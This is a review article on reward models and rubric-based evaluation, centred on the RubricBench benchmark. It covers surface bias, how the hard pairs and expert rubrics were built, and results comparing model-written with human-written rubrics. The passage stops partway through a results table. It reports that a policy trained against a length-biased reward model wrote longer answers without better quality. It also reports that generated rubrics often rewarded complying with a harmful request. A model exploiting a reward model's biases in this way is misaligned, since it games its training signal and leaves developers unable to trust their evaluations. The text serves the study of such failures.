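# Can language models write their own evaluation rubrics as well as humans? How benchmarks measure the gap

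## What rubrics are and why reward models use them

In language model evaluation, a rubric is a list of criteria that a good response to a particular prompt should meet. The word comes from teaching, where markers use rubrics to grade essays consistently. Either a person or a language model can write a rubric, and a model can usually do it for a few cents. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether model-written rubrics are as good as human ones. Much of their interest comes from a practical problem with reward models, the systems that score responses during language model training.

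### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score; some versions take two responses and return the better one. Developers use it as a stand-in for human preferences, since people cannot read everything a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, which requires no further training, the policy writes N candidate responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favor responses that the reward model scores highly, so the quality of the results depends on the quality of the scores.

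The simplest kind of reward model is the scalar reward model, which outputs a single number without giving reasons for it. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes this number as r = w · h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent the prompt and response, w is a set of learned weights, and b is a constant. Many scalar models learn from pairs of responses in which people have chosen the one they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Training raises this probability for whichever response people chose.

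Developers train a generative reward model to write out its reasoning before giving a score. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or grade responses, and it may have had no special training for evaluation. "Judge" on its own usually means any language model that evaluates responses, prompted or trained. *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for rubric-based evaluation, tests these alongside judges that work from a rubric.

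*RubricBench* argues that the reasoning step may not solve the problem of unexplained scores, because a model that can reason in any direction can invent a critique to justify the response it was already going to favour.

### Surface bias

The main complaint against reward models is surface bias, meaning that they prefer a response for its length, formatting or confident tone rather than for doing what was asked. Liu and colleagues measured this bias using votes from a public site where people compare chatbot answers. They kept 1,000 pairs in which people had chosen the shorter response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. Five scalar reward models matched people's choices 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst model matched 20.3% of the time and the best 50.7%.

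These pairs are hard by design, so the figure shows how the reward models perform when length favors the worse answer and is a poor guide to their ordinary accuracy. The reward models were also small, with eight billion parameters or fewer. But the bias carries over into training. When Liu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, against one of these reward models, its average answer grew from 274 words to 331, while an independent judge's rating of its quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. A second policy's answers grew less, from 301 words to 318.

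Reward models can be biased by surface features such as length and tone, and correcting one bias can leave another in its place. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took grade-school mathematics problems and built three answers to each: a concise correct one, an incorrect one of about the same length, and a correct one padded to well over twice that length. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. An older model did much better with padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. On a wider set of questions, tone also affected accuracy, which fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened by admitting uncertainty.

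### The case for rubrics

Rubrics are meant to change what the judge looks at. The rubric's writer decides what a good response needs before anyone reads one, so a long or well-presented answer cannot influence the standard it has to meet. *RubricBench* strictly enforces this by showing annotators the instruction but never the candidate responses.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions such as clarity or accuracy separately, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes or no. Most of the benchmarks that compare human and generated rubrics use atomic criteria. According to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), an atomic criterion should cover exactly one aspect of the response, be objective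 enough that most readers would agree on the verdict, and contain all the information needed to reach one. "Is the answer accurate and well organised?" fails the first requirement because a response could be accurate but badly organised, or the reverse.

Given a verdict v on each criterion (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and a weight w for its importance, the score is usually the weighted share of criteria passed:

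score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A judge can compare two responses by scoring both and choosing the one with the higher score. Some rubrics include criteria with negative weights, which subtract points for specific errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe further advantages of scoring criteria separately. Separate scoring reduces the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for all the others. It lets researchers compare a judge's verdicts with a person's on each criterion and find out which checks are unreliable. Anyone who disputes the total can also look up which criteria produced it. However, Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a judge may make up its written explanation after the verdict to justify it, and that judges using rubrics can still be inconsistent from one run to the next.

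### A worked example

The *RubricBench* guidelines mention a request for a walking tour for the elderly. Suppose the full prompt is: "Plan a two-hour walking tour of the old town for a group of elderly visitors, with three sights." A reasonable rubric might be:

- Does the plan include three sights?
- Does the plan fit into two hours?
- Does the plan include rest breaks?
- Is the route accessible to people who walk with difficulty?

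The prompt states only the first two requirements, though anyone who has taken an elderly relative sightseeing would think of the others. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the unstated ones implicit requirements, which are points that a well-informed person would expect even if the prompt does not ask for them.

Suppose one response is long and elegantly formatted, with a paragraph of history for every sight, but its route has no stops and ends with a climb up the cathedral tower. The other is a plain list of level streets and benches. With equal weights, the first response passes two of the four criteria and scores 0.5, while the second scores 1. Without the last two criteria, both score 1. A rubric can therefore contain only correct criteria and still be useless for comparing two responses. A judge that has to pick a winner then falls back on its general impression,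 which is open to surface bias.

### How models came to write rubrics

Judging responses against written standards predates prompt-specific rubrics. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to work such as Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a language model criticised and revised responses according to a list of written principles. People wrote those principles, and the same ones applied to every prompt. A general principle like "be harmless" doesn't help decide details specific to one prompt, such as whether a tour needs benches.

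Generated checklists made the standard specific to each instruction. In 2024 Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, in which a language model turns the user's instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. Nobody has to write the questions by hand, so the method works on prompts that no person has seen.

In 2025 several groups began using such lists as training rewards. Reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code, but most requests have no such check, and rubrics were meant to fill that gap. Viswanathan and colleagues turned instructions into checklists and rewarded the model being trained for satisfying them. Gunjal and colleagues derived rubrics from reference answers, so that the model writing the rubric had a good response to work from. Later methods also revise the rubric during training. Omissions matter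 more once a rubric supplies the reward, because the model being trained has no incentive to provide what the rubric leaves out.

### What expert rubrics cost

People write good rubrics, but they don't write all of them, mostly because of the money and time it takes. The best-known expert collection is HealthBench, which tests models on medical conversations. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations.

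*PaperBench* tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research from scratch, using 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria for only 20 papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) developed the rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper, including several full days of an expert's work. They found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, and suggested that future work try using models to help.

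Other collections are expensive in much the same way:

- PRBench has 1,100 tasks in finance and law, with 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. When independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics, they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.
- ResearchRubrics tests systems that search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts and 2,593 human-written criteria took more than 2,800 hours of labour, or roughly 28 hours per prompt.
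- ProfBench is a further collection of expert-written criteria for professional tasks.

Papers less often report the cost in dollars. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per task, and three experts worked on each task in turn. The 872 tasks cost about $154,000 in total, or around $177 each, including a reference answer.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a generated rubric at roughly a thousandth of the cost of one written by a clinician. The lead authors work for the company whose medical note-writing software the rubrics evaluate, but a ratio of that order isn't surprising given the other figures. Generation costs more when the model must investigate before it writes. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026),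 an agent takes many steps to produce a rubric for one programming task, at a median cost of $0.25, which is still far below an expert's fee.

A benchmark's developers can pay experts to write rubrics once and reuse them on every new model. Expert rubrics are harder to get for training, because each new prompt needs its own, and experts don't have time to write them for a judge that evaluates live requests. In both settings, the choice is often between a generated rubric and none.

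One compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, did this to save manual effort. Sharma and colleagues deliberately avoided it, on the grounds that a reviewer who starts from a model's draft may stay anchored to it and overlook what it omits. If they are right, a rubric that an expert edited is weaker evidence of what experts want than one an expert wrote from scratch. Comparisons between "human" and "generated" rubrics depend on whether the human rubric was written from scratch or edited from a model's draft.

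### Writing a rubric and applying it

A judge that works from its own rubric must first work out what a good response requires, before seeing one, and write those requirements as criteria. It must then decide correctly whether a response meets each criterion. In the walking-tour example, a model fails at the first step if it never thinks of rest breaks, and at the second if it has that criterion but accepts "proceed at a gentle pace" as a rest break.

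Models misapply rubrics often enough to matter. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash existing yes-or-no criteria for grading university students' answers to chemistry exam questions. Its verdicts matched the human graders' on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. The model had not written the criteria, so poor rubric writing on its part cannot explain its errors. When a judge that writes its own rubric picks the wrong response, the rubric may likewise have been good, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the judge failed at writing the rubric or at applying it.

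## How a benchmark of hard response pairs is built

To measure how much it matters who writes a rubric, researchers need pairs of responses where the better one is already known, and human-written rubrics to replace the judge's own. RubricBench has 1,147 examples, each with an instruction, two responses, a label marking the preferred one and a human-written rubric. Zhou and colleagues commissioned the rubrics but took the rest from public collections, so the benchmark depends heavily on which pairs they kept.

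### Where the pairs come from

The collections include HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons gathered by Nvidia; PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which combines votes from a public chatbot site with questions that have checkable answers; and RewardBench 2, a test for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. In Zhou and colleagues' view most pairs in these sets are too easy, because the better response is obvious. The harder subset that they kept covers five domains:

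| Domain | Share | Pairs (approx.) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 36.5% | 419 | ±5 points |
| Coding | 23.9% | 274 | ±6 points |
| STEM reasoning | 23.8% | 273 | ±6 points |
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 101 | ±10 points |
| Safety | 7.0% | 80 | ±11 points |

The last column shows the 95% sampling error for a judge that gets about half the pairs right. The error is about three points for the whole benchmark. Safety has only about 80 pairs, so safety scores are less precise than overall scores.

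The meaning of the label depends on where a pair comes from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *Support Vector Rubrics* and grouped the pairs by origin. Their categories include MBPP (short programming problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and "human-preference". Programming problems have tests and science questions have answer keys, so the preferred response in those categories is presumably the correct one. In the human-preference category, it is the one somebody liked better, which a rubric may have no way to predict.

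Reusing public data also creates overlap, since developers train judges on some of the same collections. Before training their method on HelpSteer3, Sun and colleagues deleted every training example that shared a run of thirteen tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of their test sets, which removed 4.86% of 38,459 examples. But a method trained on the remaining comparisons still learns what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to like, and some of RubricBench's labels come from the same group.

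### What makes a pair hard

A pair stayed in if it met at least one of three conditions.

One is a complex instruction, where a response has to meet several requirements at once. Some are explicit, such as "list three reasons" or "avoid loops". Others are unstated, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of explaining blockchain to grandparents, where the response has to avoid jargon even though that isn't in the prompt.

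Another is surface bias in favor of the wrong response. The rejected response must be at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted (with Markdown or LaTeX, for example), or more confident and professional in tone. The walking-tour pair described earlier would qualify because the response without rest breaks was longer and more elegant.

The remaining condition depends on how models reason about a pair. Zhou and colleagues had several judge models write out their reasoning about each pair, and kept pairs where that reasoning contained two or more distinct errors. Typical errors were steps with no basis in the prompt, contradictions between consecutive steps, and requirements that the judge lost track of. The researchers wanted cases where checking the final answer is not enough, because a correct conclusion can rest on a faulty argument.

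The March 2026 preprint does not name the judges used for this filter or report how many pairs entered under each condition. Both omissions matter for interpreting the scores.

### How the rubrics were made

Nine annotators, in three groups, wrote the rubrics. They were practitioners in the relevant domains and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, and all had experience evaluating language models. Zhou and colleagues call them experts, although their backgrounds are more mixed than those of the physicians who worked on HealthBench.

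The annotators saw the instruction but not the responses. Each rubric had to contain 2 to 10 criteria, and most had 4 to 6. Every criterion had to test a single requirement that the instruction stated or implied. The guidelines excluded criteria that depended on features of a particular response.

One prompt in the benchmark reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric, paraphrased, asks:

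- Does the response point out that key information, such as the interest rate, is missing?
- Does it avoid calculating a specific figure from guessed values?
- Does it ask the user for the missing information?

The preferred response asks for the rate, while the rejected one assumes 3% and computes an answer. The prompt does not mention clarification, so the rubric writer has to notice that the question cannot be answered as it stands.

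Two annotators drafted each rubric independently. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping criteria the annotators agreed on and removing subjective, ambiguous or inessential ones. The rubrics were next checked for contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the prompt. Finally, the team spot-checked safety and reasoning tasks and tested rubrics on held-out model responses to see whether the criteria separated better answers from worse ones.

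A RubricBench rubric is the joint work of at least three people, with revision and some testing. The generated rubrics it is compared with are usually a model's first attempt, so part of any gap between them may be due to the review process. Zhou and colleagues do not report how closely the two human drafts agreed, so the benchmark cannot show how well a single annotator's unrevised draft would have done.

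### What earlier reward benchmarks lacked

RewardBench, the best-known test of reward models, made preference accuracy the standard measure, and later benchmarks added harder prompts or more domains. Zhou and colleagues compare their benchmark with seven earlier ones and find that none combines broad coverage with human-written rubrics. RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3, PPE and RMB are broad but have no human-written rubrics, so researchers can't use them to measure how far a generated rubric falls short of a human one. PaperBench, HealthBench and ProfBench have human-written rubrics, but each covers only specialist fields.

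They also complain that the broad benchmarks no longer separate good judges from mediocre ones. On this criterion they rate RewardBench 2, RMB and PPE as failing and HelpSteer3 as a partial success, without giving a scoring rule. Results from other groups support the complaint for the original RewardBench. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6, and both models chose the preferred response about 90% of the time or more on nearly every subset of a 1,500-pair sample. When most judges score that high, a better rubric can raise their scores only slightly.

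### What selecting hard pairs does to the scores

Filtering for difficulty leaves room for scores to improve, but it also changes what an accuracy figure means. Sun and colleagues tested one judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, on RubricBench and on three general benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench). Without a rubric, the judge averaged 87.0% on the general benchmarks and scored 55.2% on RubricBench.

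Selection alone can produce a drop of that size. Suppose the judge gets 870 of 1,000 ordinary pairs right, and a filter keeps all 130 pairs the judge got wrong but only 160 of those it got right. The judge's accuracy falls from 87% to 160 / 290, or 55.2%, even though the judge has not changed. This example only illustrates the mechanism, because RubricBench's filters did not target this judge and RubricBench draws its pairs from a different pool than the general benchmarks do.

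Selection can even push accuracy below chance. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, about eleven points below the 50% expected from guessing. This makes it hard to credit rubrics with the improvement, because if pairs are included when a judge chooses wrongly without a rubric, almost anything that changes how it chooses will help, including a mediocre rubric.

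The scores below 50% may also depend on the test setup. Zhou and colleagues report 40.2% for GPT-4o-mini without a rubric, while Sun and colleagues report 56.1% for the same model on the same benchmark with a nearly identical prompt. The difference is far larger than sampling error, and neither group explains it, so it isn't settled that models do worse than guessing on these pairs.

When GPT-OSS-120B wrote its own rubrics, its accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.0% on RubricBench but fell from 87.0% to 78.5% on general benchmarks, which makes it hard to generalize from the RubricBench result. Self-written rubrics helped on pairs that mislead a judge working without rubrics, but hurt on pairs that such a judge mostly gets right. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's criteria overrode a sound general impression without replacing it with anything more precise.

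The size of the rubric gap on RubricBench also does not apply to the general benchmarks. On RubricBench, this judge scored 83.1% with human-written rubrics and 59.0% with its own, a gap of 24.1 points. The general benchmarks have no human-written rubrics, so the gap there is unknown, but it can be at most 21.5 points because the judge already scores 78.5%. It is probably smaller, since the judge still made errors with human-written rubrics on RubricBench.

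One of the filters selects pairs on which models reason badly, but none selects pairs on which people do. A model that misjudges two responses because it misunderstands the prompt could also write a poor rubric for that prompt, so this filter could widen the gap between model and human rubrics. Adding prompts chosen because human annotators overlook things in them might narrow it. Zhou and colleagues could partly address this imbalance by reporting the gap separately for pairs admitted under each condition.

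Hard pairs are still useful. In reinforcement learning, a policy gradually learns to produce whatever its reward model overrates, so pairs in which the inferior answer looks better matter most as training goes on. Developers who want to know how reliable a judge will be under those conditions have good reason to use RubricBench, but they need a different sample to estimate how often it will err on a typical request.

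Difficult pairs are also more likely to have wrong labels. If an annotator in the original collection picked the worse response, capable judges will tend to disagree with the label, and a filter that selects pairs judges get wrong may keep the pair as difficult. Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that their judge got wrong both with the human-written rubrics and with criteria learned from other preference data. They classed 5 as probable labeling errors and 18 as matters of taste with no checkable basis, and attributed the other 19 to checks the judge could not carry out reliably, such as running code. In one suspected labeling error, the response labeled better declines to answer, citing its knowledge cutoff, while the other lists dated events.

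At least five of the 1,147 pairs are mislabeled. That few errors would hardly matter, but there could be more, because Sun and colleagues looked for errors only among the pairs that both sets of criteria got wrong. They would have missed a mislabeled pair if either set agreed with its label.

### The missing length baseline

Some of the rejected responses are in the benchmark because they are much longer than the preferred ones, so a judge might score well by always choosing the shorter response, regardless of content.

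The March preprint gives no figure. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) also ran their methods on the pairs in *Rubricon*, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues include such a rule among their baselines. Tkachenko and colleagues worked from a released copy of the data, so computing the figure would take a few lines of code.

Some algebra shows why it is worth having. Let p be the share of pairs in which the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. On these the rule is always right. Let q be its accuracy on all the other pairs. Then

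accuracy = p + (1 − p)q

If length doesn't predict which response people preferred in the other pairs, q is 0.5, and the rule reaches 60% when p is one fifth. That is about the best score that self-written rubrics achieved in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If people preferred the longer response in most of the other pairs, so that q is only 0.4, p would have to be one third. Neither share would be surprising in a benchmark that selects for length bias, but pairs can also be included because of a complex prompt or a reasoning error, so p could be small.

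Scores from scalar reward models weakly suggest that surface features favor the worse answer in only some of RubricBench's pairs. The three scalar models that Zhou and colleagues tested on it scored between 47% and 50%, while scalar models averaged 32.8% in Liu and colleagues' test, where length favored the worse answer in every pair. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough.

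Length checks on other benchmarks have given very different results. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that among RewardBench pairs of clearly unequal length, the preferred answer was the longer one 49.9% of the time. Choosing the longer answer would do no better than chance on those pairs, so any judge that does well on them must be using something else. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scoring with direct preference judgments, generated outputs at different levels of quality. Choosing the longer output picked out the intended better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human annotators did so in 66.9%. Because the length rule had outperformed the annotators, the researchers produced new versions with the length difference reversed and asked the annotators to judge again. They warn that even this does not isolate length bias, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis and rewriting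 to a target length can also change quality.

The same caution would apply to a high score for the shorter-response rule on RubricBench. The rubric gap would remain, because both kinds of rubric are tested on the same pairs, but it would have to be interpreted differently. A generated checklist that asks whether the response covers one topic after another gives a long response more chances to pass. If its errors came mostly from that, correcting for length might recover much of the lost accuracy without better rubrics. Both Zhou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues told the judge to ignore length in the prompt for judging without a rubric, which is evidently not enough.

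A more informative design varies the length and formatting of responses while keeping the task the same. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses RM-Bench, which provides concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions of each response. The researchers kept the preferred response concise and varied the rejected one. Accuracy with generated rubrics generally fell as the rejected response gained length or formatting, most sharply in chat and safety. RubricBench has no matched versions, so a wrong verdict on one of its pairs could be due to length, a missed requirement, or both.

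### Can a rubric written blind still leak?

Anyone who sees two responses and knows which one won can write a criterion that describes the difference between them. The rubric will then pick the winner, but Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that this "response-induced bias" may limit how well it generalizes to other responses. RubricBench's blind annotation guards against this bias.

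That closes the most direct route by which responses could influence the rubrics, but others remain. The final quality check applied rubrics to held-out model responses to make sure the criteria could distinguish better responses from worse ones. The held-out responses presumably excluded the benchmark pair, but answers to the same prompt from similar models are likely to share its typical mistakes. If a reviewer saw a rubric fail to penalize a common mistake and added a criterion for it, the rubric would no longer come from the instruction alone. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many rubrics changed at this stage, but they describe the testing as spot checks, so it may have been few.

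Testing of this kind can improve generated rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues built a system that revises generated rubrics after trying them on sample responses, along with other checks. They measured how closely each rubric's ranking of a separate set of responses matched an expert rubric's ranking, on a scale where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. One round of revision raised the average from 0.36 to 0.41. A fair comparison would allow the same testing for generated and human rubrics, or for neither.

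The annotators may also have known what kind of benchmark they were writing for. Someone who expects a catch in every prompt will look harder for one and notice sooner that the savings question lacks an interest rate. Zhou and colleagues do not report what the annotators were told, or whether any of them had helped filter the pairs, which could have meant reading the responses before writing the rubrics.

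However, the finished rubrics fail in ways one would expect if their writers had not seen the responses. Zhou and colleagues describe a question about hydration for which both responses satisfy every criterion, so the judge must choose between them on some other basis. Sun and colleagues describe a request for a short, polite email in which the preferred reply has 244 characters and the rejected one 482. The human-written rubric rewarded completeness, and the judge picked the longer reply, which covered topics the user had not requested. An annotator who had seen both emails would probably have written a different rubric. These are single cases, and a better test would be to collect new responses to the same prompts and check whether the human-written rubrics separate good from bad as well as they do on the original pairs.

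## Changing the rubric while the judge stays the same

Zhou and colleagues use their pairs and rubrics in a controlled experiment. The same judge model, with the same settings, decides every pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human-written rubric. The instructions for applying the rubric are the same in the last two conditions, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the rubric.

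### How the judge reaches a verdict

Without a rubric, the judge reads the instruction and both responses and picks the one that answers the user better.

The judge writes its own rubric from the instruction alone, as the human annotators did. The main version of the experiment follows OpenRubrics, a rubric-generation method published in 2025. The judge is prompted to find every constraint in the instruction and sort the resulting criteria into four groups: hard constraints, the core task, optional points of style, and pitfalls to avoid.

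The judge then works through the rubric one criterion at a time, marking whether each response meets it and giving a short reason. At the end, it names a winner. The judge decides how much a failed criterion matters, because no program adds up the marks.

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ẑᵢ = zᵢ]

Here n is the number of pairs, ẑᵢ is the judge's choice on pair i, and zᵢ is the choice people made. The term in square brackets is 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they don't. The rubric gap is the judge's accuracy with human-written rubrics minus its accuracy with its own.

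### The gap for seven judges

Zhou and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, listed here from the highest score with human-written rubrics to the lowest:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human-written rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
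| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek-v3.2's gap of 27.1 points is a net gain of about 311 correct verdicts on the 1,147 pairs when the judge uses human-written rubrics instead of its own. It probably also got some pairs wrong that it had judged correctly with its own rubrics, in which case more than 311 verdicts changed.

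Each gap has a sampling error of roughly three points, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to rank the models. Gemini-3-Pro has the smallest gap, but better rubrics account for less than half of the difference between its gap and Gemini-3-Flash's. Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Flash when each used its own rubrics, and the rest of the difference comes from Pro scoring 2.8 points lower when both used the human-written ones.

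The gap is about as wide for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their ability to write rubrics, not by their reasoning ability. But GPT-5.1's rubrics may still be better than GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9 points higher when each model used its own rubrics and 9.5 points higher when both used human-written ones, so its gap was only 1.6 points wider.

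Other groups have come within two points of the table's 84.7% for human-written rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Sun and colleagues measured 83.1%, and *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), which tests ways of organizing a judge's criteria, reports an average of 83.35% over six runs. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), which draws on existing rubrics to generate new ones, got only 75.1% with human-written rubrics on 230 of the pairs. The error for a sample that small is about six points, which is not enough to explain the difference. The cause might be a different way of scoring or a weaker judge, since GPT-4o-mini scored only 73.4% in the original experiment.

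The seven judges date from mid-2024 to early 2026. Sun and colleagues added GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but did not report how either does with human-written rubrics. In October 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues still used GPT-5.1 to generate rubrics. None of the three groups tested GPT-6 or other models from autumn 2026 as judges on these pairs, so their figures don't show how large the gap is for the best current models.

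### Results by domain

The next table gives accuracy by domain for three judges, first with the judge's own rubrics and then with human-written ones. The figures for DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash come from Zhou and colleagues. Those for GPT-OSS-120B come from Sun and colleagues, who wrote their own prompt for generating rubrics.

| Domain | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
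| General chat | 61.3 → 79.7 | 54.4 → 82.1 | 54.7 → 80.6 |
| Coding | 58.7 → 92.6 | 59.0 → 88.2 | 59.0 → 86.4 |
| STEM reasoning | 55.6 → 89.2 | 65.2 → 84.4 | 64.4 → 83.6 |
| Instruction following | 62.9 → 71.0 | 74.2 → 85.5 | 69.4 → 85.5 |
| Safety | 31.3 → 95.0 | 25.3 → 91.3 | 48.8 → 92.5 |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, at 8 to 16 points. Prompts in this domain tend to state their requirements outright, so a model can copy them into its rubric.

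In coding, the gap is 27 to 34 points. For example, one user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit this and say which queries it supports. The generated rubric requires the code to handle every case and adds requirements the user never mentioned, such as a particular parsing library. With that rubric, the judge prefers a partial converter whose author claims it covers everything.

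The gap is by far the largest on safety. Zhou and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and rubric-generation method, and accuracy on the safety pairs ranged from 25% to 39%, compared with 89% to 95% for human-written rubrics. Accuracy this far below 50% means that the generated rubrics usually favored the wrong response. In one example, the user requests a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. Under the human-written rubric, the response should refuse briefly and respectfully and say that the request is inappropriate. Under the generated rubric, it should supply the requested details, so the response that complies wins.

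Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that models often lack the "safety awareness" to propose a refusal criterion. The prompt may also contribute. The OpenRubrics prompt asks for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives", which for a harmful request is close to asking for a compliance checklist. The annotators' guidelines listed safety as one of five areas that criteria could cover.

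Sun and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, which asks the model to outline what a strong answer needs and how an answer is likely to fail. Gemini-3-Flash scored 50.0% on safety with this prompt, twice its score in the original experiment. That is still no better than guessing, so the wording explains at most part of the problem. The other generation methods that Zhou and colleagues tried also did badly on safety.

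A judge may recognize that a refusal is the better response and still leave that criterion out of its rubric. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B got 60.0% of the safety pairs right with no rubric and 48.8% with its own. This evidence is weak, because the difference is only nine pairs out of 80 and Gemini-3-Flash improved with its own rubric, from 36.3% to 50.0%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model trained on safety preferences, got 77.5% right without a rubric.

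The safety pairs are too few to change the overall result much. Leaving them out would lower Gemini-3-Flash's gap from about 27 points to about 24.

### Does more computation help?

A model's first rubric may be a poor draft that more attempts or revision should improve. Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

They first had each model write up to 32 rubrics per prompt. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. They do not say how they combined the rubrics into one verdict, which could affect how much extra rubrics help. Repeated refinement did no better. With more refinement steps, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% to 58.2%. All of these changes are within sampling error.

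The third test used random subsets of the human-written criteria. Increasing the subset size from two criteria to eight raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 75.4% to 85.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.5% to 72.7%.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a contrast in scaling, in which human-written rubrics benefit from extra computation and generated ones don't. The comparison isn't really like-for-like, because sampling more rubrics means querying the same model again, which may well omit the same things each time, while adding human criteria restores parts of a finished rubric that the experimenters had withheld from the judge. Most of the human-written rubrics have only four to six criteria, so a limit of eight usually includes the whole rubric, and Gemini-3-Flash's score at eight is identical to its full-rubric score.

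With two human-written criteria picked at random, Gemini-3-Flash scored 17.4 points higher than with its own complete rubrics, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap. The OpenRubrics method produces about 15 criteria per prompt on average, so the generated rubrics had plenty of criteria, but they seem to have lacked the few that determine which response in a pair is better.

More elaborate uses of computation have also left accuracy below 60%. Sun and colleagues reproduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method that generates sample responses and repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. Building the rubrics took 9,176 sample responses and 273,232 judgments. GPT-OSS-120B then scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% it scored with rubrics it wrote in a single call.

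Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per prompt, keep the most promising one, and revise it through two rounds of adding and removing criteria, which yielded 59.8% accuracy. An AI coding agent free to build the rubric any way it liked reached 59.3%. These scores cover only pairs in which the two responses' rubric scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale up to 1. Excluding close calls would normally raise accuracy, so the figures, if anything, overstate how well the rubrics perform. Models did the extra work in both cases, and nobody has shown what a person could add with a few minutes of editing.

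### Are self-written rubrics better than none?

In the original experiment, all seven judges did better with their own rubrics than with none. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points and the others between 1.6 and 6.5. Sun and colleagues ran the same comparison on five judges and found no consistent benefit:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 |
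| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 |
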